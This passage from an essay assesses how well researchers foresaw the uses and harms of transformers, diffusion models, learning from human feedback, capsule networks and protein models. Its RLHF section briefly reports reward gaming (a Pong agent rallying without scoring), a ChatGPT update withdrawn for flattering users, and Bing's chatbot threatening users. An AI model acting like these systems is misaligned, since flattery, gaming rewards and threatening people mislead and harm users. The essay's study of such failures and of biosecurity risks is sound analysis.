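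The reviewers wrote less about the future. The NIPS (now NeurIPS) reviews of *Attention is All you Need* (2017) contain one prediction of impact. Reviewer 1, who had spent a lot of time rebuilding the system, called it "the talk of the community" and expected it to have a significant effect on language processing "almost instantly". This prediction was right and included a rough date. In 2018 Google released BERT and OpenAI released GPT, both transformers that learned from large amounts of text and then did well on many language tasks. Reviewer 2 wanted clearer mathematics and a test on long sentences. Reviewer 3 described "an approach for machine translation" and hoped for a more detailed version. None of the three discussed the paper's remark about images, audio and video, though their job was to judge the paper, not to forecast.

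Nobody named the uses outside language and media in advance. By 2019 biologists were training transformers on protein sequences, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 relied on attention to predict protein structures. In 2021 OpenAI released Codex, which wrote computer programs.

In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the central assumptions of theoretical computer science, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026). The hypothesis concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. It held that in the worst case any method for solving 3SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n. The reported method's running time grows roughly as exp(n/√log n), which for large enough n is less than exp(cn) for every constant c > 0. Lance Fortnow also wrote about the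 result on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), under the heading "The Exponential Time Refutation". Counting it as a use of the transformer assumes that the model belongs to OpenAI's GPT line, short for "generative pre-trained transformer".

A reader in 2017 could probably have done better at predicting the use of transformers on proteins. Biologists already used recurrent networks on protein sequences, so somebody who knew both fields could have expected them to try transformers instead. Code and proofs are text, so they don't require a new kind of input either. But the mathematical results also depended on enormous amounts of training text, far more computing power and new training methods. Rosenberg described a similar problem with the laser, whose use in communications depended on glass fibre, but here several developments were missing rather than one.

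### The diffusion model

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* explains the idea with a drop of ink in water. The ink starts as a dark blob with a complicated shape and spreads until the water is an even pale blue, and physicists can describe every small step in between. A programmer can do the same to a photograph by adding a little random noise at each step until only static is left, and then train a neural network to undo the steps. The trained network can gradually turn fresh static into a new picture.

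Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues introduced diffusion models in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). They tested the method on a spiral of points, strings of zeros and ones, handwritten digits and several sets of images, and concluded that it "can learn a fit to any data distribution". Later work has supported this mathematical claim, but as a prediction of uses it is as unspecific as the sentence about "many fields" in the hiss-removal example. The paper names no field that might use the method and no harm it might do.

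One of their experiments gave a better clue to later uses. They replaced a 100-by-100-pixel square in a photograph of tree bark with noise, and the model filled the gap to match its surroundings, including a crack that ran in from the left. The model received part of the data and generated a plausible remainder. A weather forecaster likewise needs tomorrow's weather given today's, and a robot's controller needs movements that suit what the camera shows. Engineers now usually supply the known part in a different way, but the 2015 experiment already showed the ability they rely on.

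Few people noticed diffusion models at first. Their pictures were worse than those from *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), the leading image generators of the time, and took much longer to produce. "I don't think at the time this was seen as exciting", Sohl-Dickstein told Quanta Magazine. In 2019 Yang Song, a doctoral student at Stanford, published a closely related method with his adviser. Song had never heard of diffusion models, although Sohl-Dickstein had developed them at the same university. He learned of the connection when Sohl-Dickstein emailed him.

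Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, brought the two lines of work together and produced pictures that could compete with those of GANs. If x₀ is the brightness of a pixel and ε is random noise, the noisy pixel is

x = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × ε

where a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over 1,000 steps. Suppose that x₀ is 0.8, a is 0.25 and ε is −1. The noisy pixel is then 0.4 − 0.866, or −0.466. The network receives the whole noisy picture and the step number and has to guess the noise in each pixel. If it guesses −0.9 for this one, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of 0.63 for the original brightness. During training, the computer adjusts the network to reduce the squared error in its guesses, which here is 0.01.

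The formula works for any data that can be written as a list of numbers, so the method is as portable as the transformer. It also borrowed the pattern of waves that Vaswani's group had designed to mark a word's place in a sentence. In a small exaptation, Ho and colleagues used this pattern to give the network the step number, which indicates how noisy the picture is.

#### What people expected in 2020

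In one of the first *broader impact statements* at NeurIPS, Ho and colleagues wrote that people could use diffusion models to make fake pictures and videos of "high profile figures for political purposes". They warned that the models pick up biases from their training data, and that these biases would grow stronger if generated pictures spread across the internet. The beneficial uses they suggested were data compression, creative work in art, photography and music, and *representation learning*, in which a network learns general features of raw data that help with other tasks, "from image classification to reinforcement learning". In the paper's conclusion, they wrote that they looked forward to trying other kinds of data, but they didn't name any.

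The most successful of these predictions was about creative work. By 2022, DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion and Imagen were turning written descriptions into pictures, after Ho and others had worked out how to steer a diffusion model with a language model. Ho had correctly predicted this use but badly underestimated how large it would become. He told Quanta Magazine that the results were "way beyond my wildest expectations" and added, "I'm not going to pretend I saw all this coming."

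Fake political pictures from diffusion models were circulating by 2023. Ho and colleagues needed little foresight to name them in 2020, since they themselves described the malicious uses of image generators as "well-known". Compression with diffusion models has so far remained mostly a research topic. The models have been used for representation learning, but this has mattered much less than the pictures.

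The NeurIPS reviews of *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) mention no use beyond generating images. Reviewer 1 thought the work might inspire others, but worried that needing hundreds of steps per image might make the method "excessively slow for practical applications". Reviewer 4 called it a "simple idea with reasonably good result". The meta-reviewer, who summed up the discussion, asked how the method differed from Song's and whether the model had memorized its training images.

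The concern about speed was reasonable, but within months other researchers found ways to use far fewer steps. Whether a method is too slow also depends on what it replaces, and the reviewer was comparing it with other image generators.

#### Weather, robots and sexual images

Weather forecasters usually compare a new method with a physics simulation that runs for hours on a supercomputer. GenCast, a diffusion model that Google DeepMind introduced in December 2023, can produce a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on a single chip. Given the two most recent states of the weather, it starts with random noise over a map of the globe and removes the noise until it has a plausible state for 12 hours later. It then repeats the process from that state. Different noise gives a different forecast, so forecasters can run it many times and count how often a storm appears. *Probabilistic Weather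 Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Price and colleagues, 2024) reports that GenCast was more accurate than the leading European system on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead.

Robots benefit from the same ability to generate several possibilities. Suppose people teach a robot to push a block past an obstacle, and half of them go left and half go right. A program that learns the average movement will push the block straight into the obstacle. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi and colleagues (2023) instead had the robot start with a random sequence of movements and remove the noise using images from its camera, so that it settled on one side. They reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods.

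It is debatable whether Ho and colleagues predicted the use of diffusion models in robotics. They mentioned reinforcement learning, which engineers often use to train robots, but they meant that diffusion might teach a network features that might help with such tasks. In *Diffusion Policy*, the model generates the movements itself, and it learns by imitating people, not by reinforcement. A generous scorer could count the prediction as half right, but a robotics engineer would have learned little from it. Nobody mentioned weather or protein design, though biochemists were using the diffusion program RFdiffusion to design proteins by the end of 2022.

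The most serious omission is sexual imagery. After the company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download in August 2022, people used it to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. This did not require a long chain of further inventions, and the abuse wasn't new. People had been using other AI software to put women's faces into pornographic videos since 2017, and newspapers had covered it widely. Hecht and colleagues proposed that authors should at least discuss harms already in the news, and that rule would have covered this one.

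Ho and colleagues wrote that their work might "amplify any impacts" of image generators, which would include sexual imagery. Their warning about bias was more relevant to such imagery. The computer scientist Anima Anandkumar told Quanta Magazine that when she asked an app based on a diffusion model for stylized portraits of herself, many were "highly sexualized", while men's were not.

### Learning from human feedback

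In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries different actions and adjusts itself to earn more *reward*, a number that a programmer's formula assigns to what it does. This works well for a game with a score. It is much harder to write a formula for a good backflip, although anyone can recognize one. A careless formula may also let the program earn the reward without doing what the programmer wanted.

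Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with people's judgments. The program acts, and a person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and picks the better one. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices. The program then trains to earn reward from that network, and new clips go to the person as it improves. If the reward model gives the two clips totals of r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

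P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If the first clip's total is 2 and the second's is 1, the softmax function from the trophy example again gives 73%, here as the chance that the person picks the first clip. If the person picks the second clip, training lowers the first clip's total and raises the second's.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the true reward formula, although results on seven Atari games were more mixed. People had to judge less than 1% of what the program did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 judgments would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for an Atari game.

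The method can be applied to other tasks because the person only has to say which of two things is better. The reward model's formula is the same whether those things are backflips or paragraphs. But Christiano and colleagues didn't mention paragraphs. Their examples of tasks that lack a good formula were cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, and they hoped for "practical applications of deep RL to complex real-world tasks". They presented the work partly as safety research, a step towards AI systems that pursue what people actually want. The closest they came to mentioning chatbots was citing a 2012 paper on using preferences to control dialogue.

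The NIPS reviews of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) were divided. Reviewer 1 expected the paper to "get a lot of attention from the community". Reviewer 2 called it a trivial extension of earlier methods, and Reviewer 3 thought its contributions "rather incremental". Reviewers 2 and 3 had a point about novelty, since Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they had mainly scaled up an existing approach. But novelty was a poor guide to how the method would be used, because scaling it up reduced the need for human feedback enough to make it practical.

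OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after training a language model on people's comparisons of answers so that it would give answers they liked. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. By 2023 human feedback was a standard part of training leading chatbots, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

Christiano and colleagues were better at foreseeing how the method could fail. When they stopped collecting new human judgments during training, one program learned to avoid losing points at the video game Pong but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. It was earning reward from a network that had captured only part of what people wanted. A similar problem occurred with ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that flattered users too much. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings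 had probably contributed.

#### Did anyone privately expect chatbots?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano recalls that language models were part of the plan for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) almost from the start. Christiano tried a prototype with an older kind of network in mid-2017, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but the team completed its first such project in 2019.

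These memories may be inaccurate, but they are specific and include a failure. They suggest that someone at OpenAI had the right kind of data in mind five years before ChatGPT, though readers of the published paper could not have known this. The plan was also for research on keeping AI systems under control, which falls short of predicting a popular product.

The failed prototype shows how much the use depended on another invention. The human-feedback paper and the transformer paper both went online on 12 June 2017. ChatGPT needed both, as well as a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, so a reviewer who read only one of the papers would have seen at most half of what it required. Ovadya and Whittlestone's composition problem therefore applies to useful products as well as to misuse.

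Christiano thought the safety research had done little to speed up the commercial race that worried many safety researchers. In Christiano's view, the method was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Other people would also have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. Christiano's "wild" guess was that this work and early language-model training at OpenAI had together brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

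A critic replied that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been available since 2020 and had caused far less excitement. The critic thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as roughly $10 billion of extra investment, and attributed most of that effect to human feedback. Christiano answered that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use, was trained for conversation, and reached a public that hadn't realized how good language models had become.

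They had only weak evidence to argue over. OpenAI had released one model that learned from its most highly rated answers and a later one that learned from a reward model. Christiano had seen "real but modest" differences in comparisons of the two, but another reader pointed out that their underlying training data might also have differed. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had insulted and threatened users in early 2023. Some people guessed that it had been released without this kind of training, but Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

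By the end, Christiano and the critic were closer than they had first seemed. Christiano would accept a figure of $10 billion if total investment in AI was $200–500 billion. He estimated that without ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Another critic argued that if others would have done the work anyway, it had achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it had done harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner can matter a great deal, and that any harm had to be weighed against the benefits.

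The first critic also recalled arguing for about two years that human feedback would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano, one of the method's inventors, apparently doubted this at the time, reasoning that companies would already be working on the method if it were so valuable. The critic admitted that this memory might be wrong. If it is right, someone outside the project foresaw the commercial use a year or more ahead.

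### Scoring the predictions

A use counts as named in the table if authors or reviewers identified its field or task in writing when the paper came out. The table leaves out experiments in the papers, general remarks about "other tasks", and bias, because it is a side effect. Lead times are for the important uses.

| Method | Important uses named | Important uses not named | Recall | Precision | Lead time |
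|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Other language tasks, images, audio, video | Proteins, code, mathematical proofs, deceptive text | 4/8 (50%) | 4/4 (100%) | 1–2 years |
| Diffusion (2015) | None | Creative work, political fakes, sexual imagery, weather, robots, proteins | 0/6 | No uses named | – |
| Diffusion (2020) | Creative work, political fakes | Sexual imagery, weather, robots, proteins | 2/6 (33%) | 3/4 (75%) | 2–3 years |
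| Human feedback (2017) | None | Chatbots | 0/1 | 0/1 so far (household robots) | – |

The percentages depend heavily on how one divides the uses and what one counts as a prediction. Counting art, photography and music separately raises recall for the 2020 diffusion paper from 33% to 50%. Counting Christiano's recollection as a prediction raises recall for human feedback from zero to 100%, with a lead time of five years. The list of important uses was also chosen in hindsight, and another scorer would choose a different one.

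Every important use that somebody named involves language, pictures, sound or video, and nobody named a use in science or engineering. This pattern is more reliable than the numbers. It matches how the invented hiss-removal method turned out, and it fits Polanyi's account of what scientists know.

Some of the missed uses came no later than the predicted ones. Transformers for photographs and for proteins both existed by 2019, and diffusion models reached art and protein design in the same year. So a longer lead time doesn't explain why the authors predicted the uses for pictures and missed those for proteins. It seems more likely that they knew people who worked on pictures but not people who worked on proteins.

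The scores on harms give some support to both sides of the argument about foresight. Of the three harmful uses in the table, the papers mention only political fakes, which were already well known. Sexual imagery was also well known, so mentioning it would not have required foresight. Nobody had asked for a discussion of harm in the transformer paper.

### A method that did not spread

These methods are in the table because they succeeded, so they can't show how often promising methods fail. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* is a useful comparison. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton presented it at NIPS in 2017, the same conference as the transformer and human feedback papers. Geoffrey Hinton was one of the most famous researchers in AI, and the press reported the work as a possible new direction for the field.

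An ordinary artificial neuron outputs one number. A *capsule* is a group of neurons that outputs a list of numbers, which can represent both whether an object is present and details such as its angle and size. Each capsule for a part, such as a nose, predicts what the capsule for the whole face should output. When the predictions from several parts match, the network strengthens those parts' connections to the face capsule. Hinton hoped that such networks would recognize objects from new angles and need fewer training examples than the *convolutional* networks then in use, which search a picture for small patterns.

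In early tests, the network misclassified only 0.25% of handwritten digits and was very good at separating digits that overlapped. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, its error rate was 10.6%, far worse than the best systems of the time. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton thought there were fundamental reasons to expect capsules to be a better approach, but that overtaking a mature technology would probably take many more small insights. They compared capsule research to the stage that recurrent networks for speech recognition had reached at the beginning of the century. Those networks did eventually succeed.

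In the nine years since 2017, capsules have inspired many papers but no widely used system. Researchers who wanted something better than convolutional networks for images mostly turned to transformers. The prediction had no date, so it isn't strictly false, but it hasn't come true so far.

Computer hardware is part of the reason. Barham and Isard, two Google engineers, used capsules as their main example in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). The calculations in a capsule network are fairly ordinary, but they didn't match the operations that programmers had already optimized for AI chips, so they ran slowly and used too much memory. The transformer consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which those chips do extremely well. Vaswani and colleagues had designed it to run in parallel, and Reviewer 1 had noticed how fast it was on graphics chips. A forecaster in 2017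 might therefore have learned more about the two methods' prospects from a chip engineer than from an expert on vision or language.

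## Protein and molecule models

Nobody named proteins as a use when the transformer and diffusion papers came out. But the people who later built protein models were biologists or worked closely with them, so they were much nearer to the eventual uses, and biology has a long history of worry about weapons. If people foresee nearby uses more easily than distant ones, and harms more easily than benefits, predictions about protein models should be better.

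The later uses of protein and molecule models were partly predicted. Biologists named most of the broad uses early, and one developer asked outside experts about misuse before releasing its model. But specialists were badly wrong about the speed of progress, and a team of drug designers didn't think about misuse until it was invited to give a talk on the subject.

### Predicting, reading and designing proteins

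A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In Science Friday's *How Alphafold Has Changed Biology Research, 5 Years On* (2025), the Google DeepMind scientist John Jumper compares folding to a flat-pack bookshelf that builds itself when you open the box. Scientists can easily read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but measuring the shape can take a doctoral student a year and cost about $100,000. Over more than fifty years, scientists had collected about 200,000 measured shapes in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

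AlphaFold 2 learned from that archive to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes it in full. Many of its clues come from evolution. Suppose a protein's 12th amino acid is large and its 80th is small in some species, the reverse is true in others, and the two are never both large. They probably touch in the folded protein, where there isn't room for two large ones. AlphaFold 2 compares many related sequences to find patterns like this, and it does worse on proteins with few known relatives. It also estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is likely to be.

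A *protein language model* learns from amino acid sequences alone. Alexander Rives and colleagues, then at Facebook, posted an early one, part of the ESM family, in 2019. They hid some of the amino acids in about 250 million sequences and trained a transformer to predict them. To predict them well, the model has to learn patterns that reflect how proteins fold and function, much as a chatbot learns grammar.

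RFdiffusion designs proteins that don't exist in nature. A designer might want a protein that sticks to a particular spot on a tumour cell. The program starts with backbone atoms in random positions and removes this noise until they form a plausible backbone for such a protein. A second program chooses amino acids that ought to fold into that backbone, and a structure predictor checks whether they would. The designer then makes the most promising candidates in a laboratory, where many fail.

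### What structural biologists expected

Since 1994, researchers have tested methods for predicting protein structures in a competition called CASP. As *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains, competitors receive the sequences of proteins whose structures other groups are still measuring, so nobody can look up the answers. Predictions improved slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, and competitors still could not accurately predict the structures of difficult proteins.

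DeepMind won the 2018 round of CASP, the protein structure prediction competition, with the first AlphaFold. CASP's main score is roughly the percentage of a protein that a program gets right. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist who had also competed, estimated that if the recent trend continued, the average score for difficult proteins would reach about 85 in four years, enough to call the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape solved. But he saw no particular reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas, and he suspected that people had gone home a bit too optimistic.

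Two years later AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 and made the best prediction for 88 of the 97 targets. Some people on Twitter credited AlQuraishi with having predicted this. AlQuraishi (2020) replied in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, "I most certainly had not!" and explained that he hadn't expected such accuracy until the late 2020s. His memory is the only evidence for that date, since he had never written it down, but it is more believable because it makes his forecasting look worse.

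Other specialists were just as surprised. When CASP's organizer John Moult told the meeting that AlphaFold 2 had "largely solved" the problem, many attendees were in denial, according to Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024). A researcher wrote on the blog Blopig that they had chosen structure prediction for their doctorate believing it needed years more work, and that they might now have to change topic.

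These experts had misjudged when the method would work. AlQuraishi did much better at predicting what people would use it for. Some of the forecasts in his 2020 post are specific enough to compare with later events, many of which Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold*, describe in a review of its first five years:

| AlQuraishi's forecast, December 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
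| Structures will help to show which mutations cause disease | DeepMind built AlphaMissense, a model for this purpose, in 2023 |
| "Possibly protein design" | Biochemists were designing proteins with RFdiffusion by the end of 2022 |
| Predicting how proteins fit together will be easier than predicting single proteins was | DeepMind released models for this in 2021 and 2024 |
| Probably little effect on drug discovery in the short term | No drug had reached the market by November 2025 |
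| Demand for X-ray measurement of structures will begin to fall after three to five years | Scientists who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more new measured structures |

The last forecast looks doubtful so far, although the 40% covers every method of measurement and may partly reflect productive laboratories adopting AlphaFold sooner. The forecast about drugs was right because, as AlQuraishi said, most of a drug's cost comes after the early stage that structures help with. Jumper made the same point five years later, when he told Science Friday that a structure costs about $100,000 and a drug about a billion dollars.

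AlQuraishi was much less certain than the table suggests. He wrote that he didn't really know what having so many structures would mean in practice, and compared biologists to the first television networks, which showed people talking because radio had done that. His forecasts were still specific enough that a geneticist could have learned something from them, unlike a promise of uses in "many fields".

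DeepMind's *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) also mentions drug development and deliberate changes to proteins as uses of protein structures. According to AlQuraishi, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis had named protein design as a goal by December 2020.

The use of structure predictors to design proteins was fairly easy to predict because there was a precedent. According to *‘I think the only limit is our imagination’* (Ireland, 2026), an interview with the biochemist David Baker, his group wrote a program called Rosetta to predict structures decades before AlphaFold, and soon realized that they could run it backwards to design proteins. By 2020 Baker's laboratory and another had done the same with a neural network similar to the first AlphaFold. RFdiffusion, also from Baker's laboratory, is a structure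 predictor retrained to generate new backbones. Protein scientists had already seen predictors used for design twice, so it might have surprised them less than computer scientists.

AlQuraishi's guess was still a little off. He wondered whether AlphaFold 2 could design proteins, and suspected that it would do poorly on shapes unlike anything in nature. Designers have more often used it to check candidates generated by other programs. Checking designs takes different abilities from producing them, so a reviewer who asked only whether AlphaFold could design proteins would have missed its most important contribution to design.

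Some uses of AlphaFold were unexpected. Jumper told Fortune (2025) that its impact had "really exceeded all of our expectations". Hassabis and colleagues describe European scientists who used it to study an immune protein in honeybees, and whose results now guide the breeding of healthier bees. People expected biologists to use structures to understand proteins, so a generous scorer could count the honeybee work as foreseen, though no bee breeder could have learned of it from anything written in 2020.

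The record of ESM is similar. Rives and colleagues presented their work as a step towards AI that could predict and generate biological sequences, and tested it on the effects of mutations. A 2026 survey of biological AI by Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps databases of AI models, found 253 models adapted from existing ones. Of these, 58 started from ESM-2, a later member of the ESM family, and only 7 from AlphaFold 2. Predicting the effects of mutations is among the common tasks, so the ESM team named the right kind of use. But a reviewer who approved ESM-2 in 2022 could not have examined the 58 models that other people later made from it.

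### What DeepMind asked about AlphaFold

DeepMind thought about misuse earlier than most. According to *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), the company asked while preparing for CASP in 2020 how AlphaFold might speed up biology, what unintended consequences it might have, and how to share it responsibly. The developers lacked strong expertise in many of these areas, so they consulted more than 30 outside specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other subjects.

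The developers were cautious at first. The specialists concluded that AlphaFold wouldn't make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins, because so many practical obstacles remained, but that future advances would need careful evaluation. Many also argued strongly for free access. DeepMind published the code in July 2021, and by 2022 it was offering more than 200 million predicted structures for free.

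The consultation also changed the release in a way unrelated to weapons. DeepMind had considered leaving out the predictions in which AlphaFold had little confidence, but outside experts persuaded the company to keep them and label them clearly. Biologists now often take low confidence as a hint that part of a protein naturally has no fixed shape.

AlphaFold 3, which followed in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and the small molecules in most drugs. Griffin, Howard and colleagues write in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) that DeepMind had by then asked more than 50 experts, in fields from DNA synthesis to virology and national security, about possible benefits and risks. That count covers all of AlphaFold's development, so it probably includes the earlier 30. DeepMind staff also wrote an assessment of how likely and how serious various harms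 were, which an internal council reviewed. They concluded that AlphaFold 3 was safe to release because it didn't materially increase risk compared with the best structure predictors already available. Jumper told the press the same thing (Fortune, 2024).

Outsiders can't check much of this. The company published its first account fourteen months after releasing the code, and the second on the day it announced AlphaFold 3. Neither account names the experts or describes any disagreement among them. Griffin and colleagues say the work began in 2020, when few people were discussing AI and biosecurity, but they were writing in 2024. We have good evidence that a consultation took place, but weaker evidence of what anyone foresaw if a prediction counts only when it appears in a text dated before the event.

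The conclusion also depends on the comparison with existing tools. Each new model may add only a little to the last one, and if every developer compares its model only with the previous one, nobody assesses their combined effect. Shevlane and Dafoe had a similar worry about researchers who publish because somebody else soon will. Griffin and colleagues seem aware of the problem, since they list assessing whole suites of biotechnologies, instead of single ones, as future work. That would also respond to Ovadya and Whittlestone's composition problem.

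Another weakness is the claim by Griffin and colleagues that AlphaFold isn't a design tool and so needs a different approach to biosecurity from the models that are. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, a public list of developers' precautions, classifies AlphaFold 3 as a possible protein design tool, and Jumper told Science Friday that scientists use AlphaFold when they design proteins. Griffin and colleagues were describing what DeepMind had built, but a hazard review also has to consider what other people will do with it. In this case, people were already using AlphaFold in protein design well before the review.

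DeepMind initially withheld the code of AlphaFold 3. It offered most of the system's abilities for free on its own server, where it blocked a small number of viral proteins as an experiment in screening. An article from ASBMB, the American biochemistry society, reports that the editor-in-chief of *Nature* appeared to attribute the missing code to concerns about biosecurity and ethics, although DeepMind had never explicitly given that reason. DeepMind also had a commercial reason to withhold the code, since its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses the technology to develop drugs. As with Face2Face, the developers' decision to hold something back is poor evidence that they foresaw its misuse.

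DeepMind has become more selective about who can use its newest systems. In *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs offer them to "trusted researchers" working on vaccines and other defences, and describe testing the Gemini models for dangerous abilities. The experts had warned in 2020 that later advances would need a fresh assessment, and they seem to have been right.

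### An invitation to think about misuse

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small American company that uses AI to look for new medicines. In 2021 the organizers of a Swiss government conference invited it to give a talk on how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The conference takes place every two years, and scientists and disarmament experts use it to discuss what new research could mean for the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

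Fabio Urbina and colleagues at the company had built a program to find medicines. As a test, they set it to look for poisons instead, and within hours it had generated thousands of molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The team made none of the molecules and left the details of the work out of its 2022 article.

"The thought had never struck us", the team admitted about the possibility of misuse. Its members had been vaguely aware that people who handle germs or toxic chemicals have to think about security, but they worked on computers and assumed this didn't concern them. They had even run projects on Ebola and nerve poisons without seeing the connection. They called themselves naive, and added that nobody had trained them to consider misuse and that machine-learning research didn't require it. They also knew of no recent papers on comparable models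 that discussed the problem.

This strongly supports the view of Hecht and colleagues that researchers could foresee many harms if somebody made them look. Urbina's team needed no scientific advance to see the danger. It already had the software and expertise, and once it had a reason to ask the question, it could answer it in an afternoon. The case is also evidence against relying on researchers to raise such questions unprompted, because this team had worked close to the hazard for years without doing so.

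The disarmament experts came up with the general idea, and the drug designers supplied the particular case. Neither group would likely have produced the result alone, because a weapons-control reviewer might not have known what the software could do, and its makers hadn't thought about weapons.

In *A different shade of grey* (2022), a reply to Urbina and colleagues, the computational scientist Chris von Csefalvay called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons "unreasonable" and remarked that we already have enough of them. This is a good objection because, on Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, a list of new poisons is little help to an attacker who can look up the old ones and would still have to make the poison. The toxicity scores were also untested predictions. So the episode is better evidence about what researchers overlook than about the size of the risk.

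Publishing the work also created a risk. Leaving out the details removed what Bostrom calls the data hazard, but readers could still misuse the general idea, which he calls an idea hazard. The team published because it judged that its colleagues needed the warning. It recommended ethics training for computing students, a code of conduct for companies and a way to report suspicious work, and said it would restrict access to its own future models.

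### Pledges and safeguards

Protein designers began to organize in October 2023, when Baker's Institute for Protein Design held a summit on AI safety in Seattle. According to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries then signed a statement promising to avoid research "likely to cause overall harm". The Institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* later reported more than 170 signatories. They agree to report worrying research and to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that check orders for hazards. According to GeekWire, the statement also calls for safety reviews of new models before release.

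In DailyAI's *Researchers create voluntary safety rules for AI protein design* (2024), the signatories justify the new approach by "anticipated advances in this field" rather than a known attack. Their pledge is therefore a written prediction of hazard from the people who build the models, but it specifies no date or particular misuse.

The signatories put much of their trust in screening DNA orders, which doesn't depend on better predictions. A designed protein is harmless until somebody makes it, so they regard the manufacture of DNA as "a key biosecurity checkpoint", as quoted by The Decoder. A DNA company can refuse a dangerous order without knowing which AI model the customer used or what its developers foresaw. But the company has to recognize the order as dangerous, and Griffin and colleagues note that AI design tools might produce sequences that current checks miss. Experts who met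 in January 2025 for the *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* made screening that can cope with AI one of their main recommendations.

Some developers have also built precautions into the models. The Evo models, from the nonprofit Arc Institute, were trained on DNA in roughly the way ESM was trained on proteins. Their developers left certain viral sequences out of the training data to limit what the models learned about those viruses. ESM3's developers did the same for the downloadable version. These decisions required someone to foresee a hazard, but only in outline, because a developer can exclude a group of dangerous viruses without working out what an attacker would do with them. Epoch AI warns that a determined user with a copy of the model may be able to undo such an exclusion, so the exclusion offers limited protection.

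Such precautions are rare. In 2025 Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards on fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models, although the most capable ones tended to have more. Epoch AI's 2026 survey covered 1,196 models released since September 2024:

| | Share with documented safeguards |
|---|---|
| All models | 3.2% |
| The 72 most notable models | 35% |
| The most advanced general language models | 95% |
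| All other models | 1.4% |

By these percentages, about 38 models have safeguards, and more than half of those are general systems such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Only about 17 of the nearly 1,200 specialized biological models have any. Only 2.5% of all models had a documented risk assessment before release, so DeepMind's consultation was highly unusual.

These figures don't show that the other developers were careless, because many biological models probably need no safeguards. Nobody knows what share of them could help an attacker, so 1.4% could be far too low or about right. Epoch AI also used a language model to read most of the papers and could count only the precautions that developers had written about. The two surveys covered different models, so the small rise between them doesn't show a trend.

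### Predicted harm and actual harm

Nobody has publicly documented a serious harm from a protein or molecule model. In September 2022 DeepMind knew of no misuse of AlphaFold, and in May 2024 Griffin and colleagues knew of no credible report of anyone trying to cause harm with a biological design model. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, still treated the danger as potential.

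None of the warnings had a date, so it would be wrong to give them a precision of zero. An attack of this kind would also be rare, and a few years without a known attack are compatible with a serious risk. Governments might also keep an attempt secret. Safeguards inside the models can't be the main reason for the lack of harm, because so few models have them. More likely, few people want to carry out such an attack, and those who do face the practical obstacles that DeepMind's experts described or have easier methods available.

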